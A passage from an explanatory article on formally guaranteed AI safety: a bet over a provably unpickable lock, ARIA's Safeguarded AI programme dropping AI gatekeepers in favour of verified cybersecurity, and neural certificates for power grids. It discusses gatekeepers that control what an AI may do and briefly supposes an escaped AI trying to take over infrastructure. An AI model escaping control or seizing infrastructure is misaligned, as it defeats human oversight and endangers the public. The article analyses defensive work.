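- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone really produced the locks, each gives half of his stake to charity.

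Pickers must be able to study the design in advance, so the lock can't rely on secrecy. Goldhaber at first questioned the need for three copies, arguing that even one working lock would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock someone can make only once has little practical use, and that a picker might damage the only copy. A moderator of the LessWrong forum agreed to settle disputes, and expected to defer to a vote of the team that runs the site.

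Goldhaber could take his side of the bet while thinking that the lock would probably never exist. If p is the probability that he wins, and we ignore the charity outcome, he breaks even when 10,000p = 1,000(1 − p), which gives p = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. He later said that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project on physical systems to start within about six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how far AI alone might speed things up.

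By July 2026, neither side had declared the bet settled, and nobody in the discussion had reported a lock that met the terms. The first deadline is 31 December 2026. Anyone starting in December would have at most a month to design a lock, verify it and make three copies, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win unless a suitable lock already exists.

If he wins because nobody tried, we learn little about whether such a lock is possible. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the lock is feasible and, if it is, a 10 per cent chance that someone will build it in time. If the deadline passes without a lock, your estimate of its feasibility should fall only to about 47 per cent. We would learn much more from a lock that defeated expert pickers, because it would show that a useful guarantee can hold for a physical device under real attack, though this would still be far from a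 guarantee about a virus.

Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that he meant these projects *should* happen, not that they would. Two years is a short time for a new branch of engineering, but a lock is a small project, and the lack of an attempt suggests that it wasn't a priority for anyone in the field.

### ARIA changes its plan

ARIA had far more money to spend. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the GSAI paper. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This success would then help build a political consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, which let an action through only if it comes with a valid proof.

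The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The machine learning strand would have paid a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use the tools. In 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of that team shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple explained the decision that November in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team, because general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. When he mentioned this to a colleague, the colleague asked why they didn't stop the selection immediately, and Dalrymple quickly agreed to stop it.

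ARIA kept the £18 million set aside for machine learning in the programme and moved it to the tools. It still had faith in formal methods but decided to leave building the AI to others. That looks like a good decision so far. AI agents completed long mathematical proofs in 2026, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

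Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes that AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected in early 2024, which is why the £18 million moved. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would now try to make society more resilient.

This is a big change in what the proofs are for. A gatekeeper restricts what a powerful AI can do, while resilience means strengthening the things that an AI, or a person using one, might attack. Resilience can help even if the attacker's AI has no gatekeeper. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 post, points out that secure infrastructure is worth having regardless of AI. It adds that the threat of superintelligence could justify spending far more on protection than would otherwise be worthwhile, since a very well defended power grid might make it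 harder for an escaped AI to take over.

The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for links between critical infrastructure systems. These links, in power grids, water systems and air traffic control, used to run over dedicated wires, but many now run over the internet. He wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner, and it takes less time to find out whether something works in information technology. Ammann adds that AI is getting better at cyberattacks, and that the HACMS trials had shown that verified components could withstand skilled hackers.

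Teams funded under a 2026 call are to build security-critical components that are ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main properties. One of the projects, Keystone, involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Keystone will verify software that runs language models for many customers at once. A flaw in that software could let one customer see another's queries on a shared chip, or cut everyone off from the service.

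### Feasibility, politics and timing

It is tempting to treat the end of the gatekeeper plan as an admission that gatekeepers don't work. But Ammann's stated reason for giving up on consensus concerns governments and companies. A gatekeeper could work perfectly and still protect nobody if the most powerful AI systems ran without it. ARIA's other decisions say more about feasibility:

| Decision | Feasibility | Politics or timing |
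|---|---|---|
| Move £18 million from machine learning to tools | AI will find proofs sooner than ARIA expected | There is less time to prepare |
| Stop relying on consensus about gatekeepers | Little either way | Agreement is unlikely to come in time |
| Start with cybersecurity | Verified software has already withstood attacks | AI attacks are an urgent problem, and results come quickly |
| Leave most physical systems for later | The tools need to mature first | Physical projects take longer to test |

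Ammann still wants to extend the work to physical systems, including energy, transport and medical devices, as the tools improve. But she says finding an ordinary proof that a neural network controller keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. Instead, she proposes a neural certificate, a learned version of the energy in Omohundro's spring example. Suppose the certificate, V, assigns a number to every state of the grid, every dangerous state has a V above 10, and the grid starts with a V of 4. If the controller never lets V rise, the grid can never reach a dangerous state. AI can search for a suitable V, and a small, trusted checker then only has to confirm that V has these properties.

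This divides the work sensibly, but the checker has to cover every state the grid could be in. When both V and the controller are neural networks, it has to prove bounds on them, which current verifiers can do only when the networks are small or have few inputs. The result also depends on the model of the grid. Ammann's plan is therefore evidence that well-informed people think guarantees for physical systems are worth pursuing, but not that anyone knows how to provide them at full scale.

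For scientific models, including those of epidemics and economies, she suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic doesn't contradict itself, for instance by counting the same patient as both infected and recovered, but it could still badly underestimate how fast the disease spreads. Consistency would make such models easier to audit, but a safety guarantee needs a sound model.

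The plan lists 39 examples of possible applications, from operating-system kernels to vaccine supply chains. None is about making a chatbot honest or preventing it from manipulating people. These are only examples, so the omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Ammann's earlier view that chatbots are a poor fit for GSAI.

ARIA's spending, like Goldhaber's $1,000, doesn't mean it expects to succeed. The agency exists to fund work that probably wouldn't happen otherwise, and the programme is aimed at applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. An £18 million project with a 10 per cent chance of producing £200 million a year would have an expected return of £20 million after one year of full use, so a funder could reasonably pay for it while expecting it to fail.

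The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann is still unsure how much AI will help. The funding call argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small checker can reject a bad proof wherever it came from. This is true of the proof itself, but Ammann notes that the benefit still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. As proofs become easier to produce, she expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.
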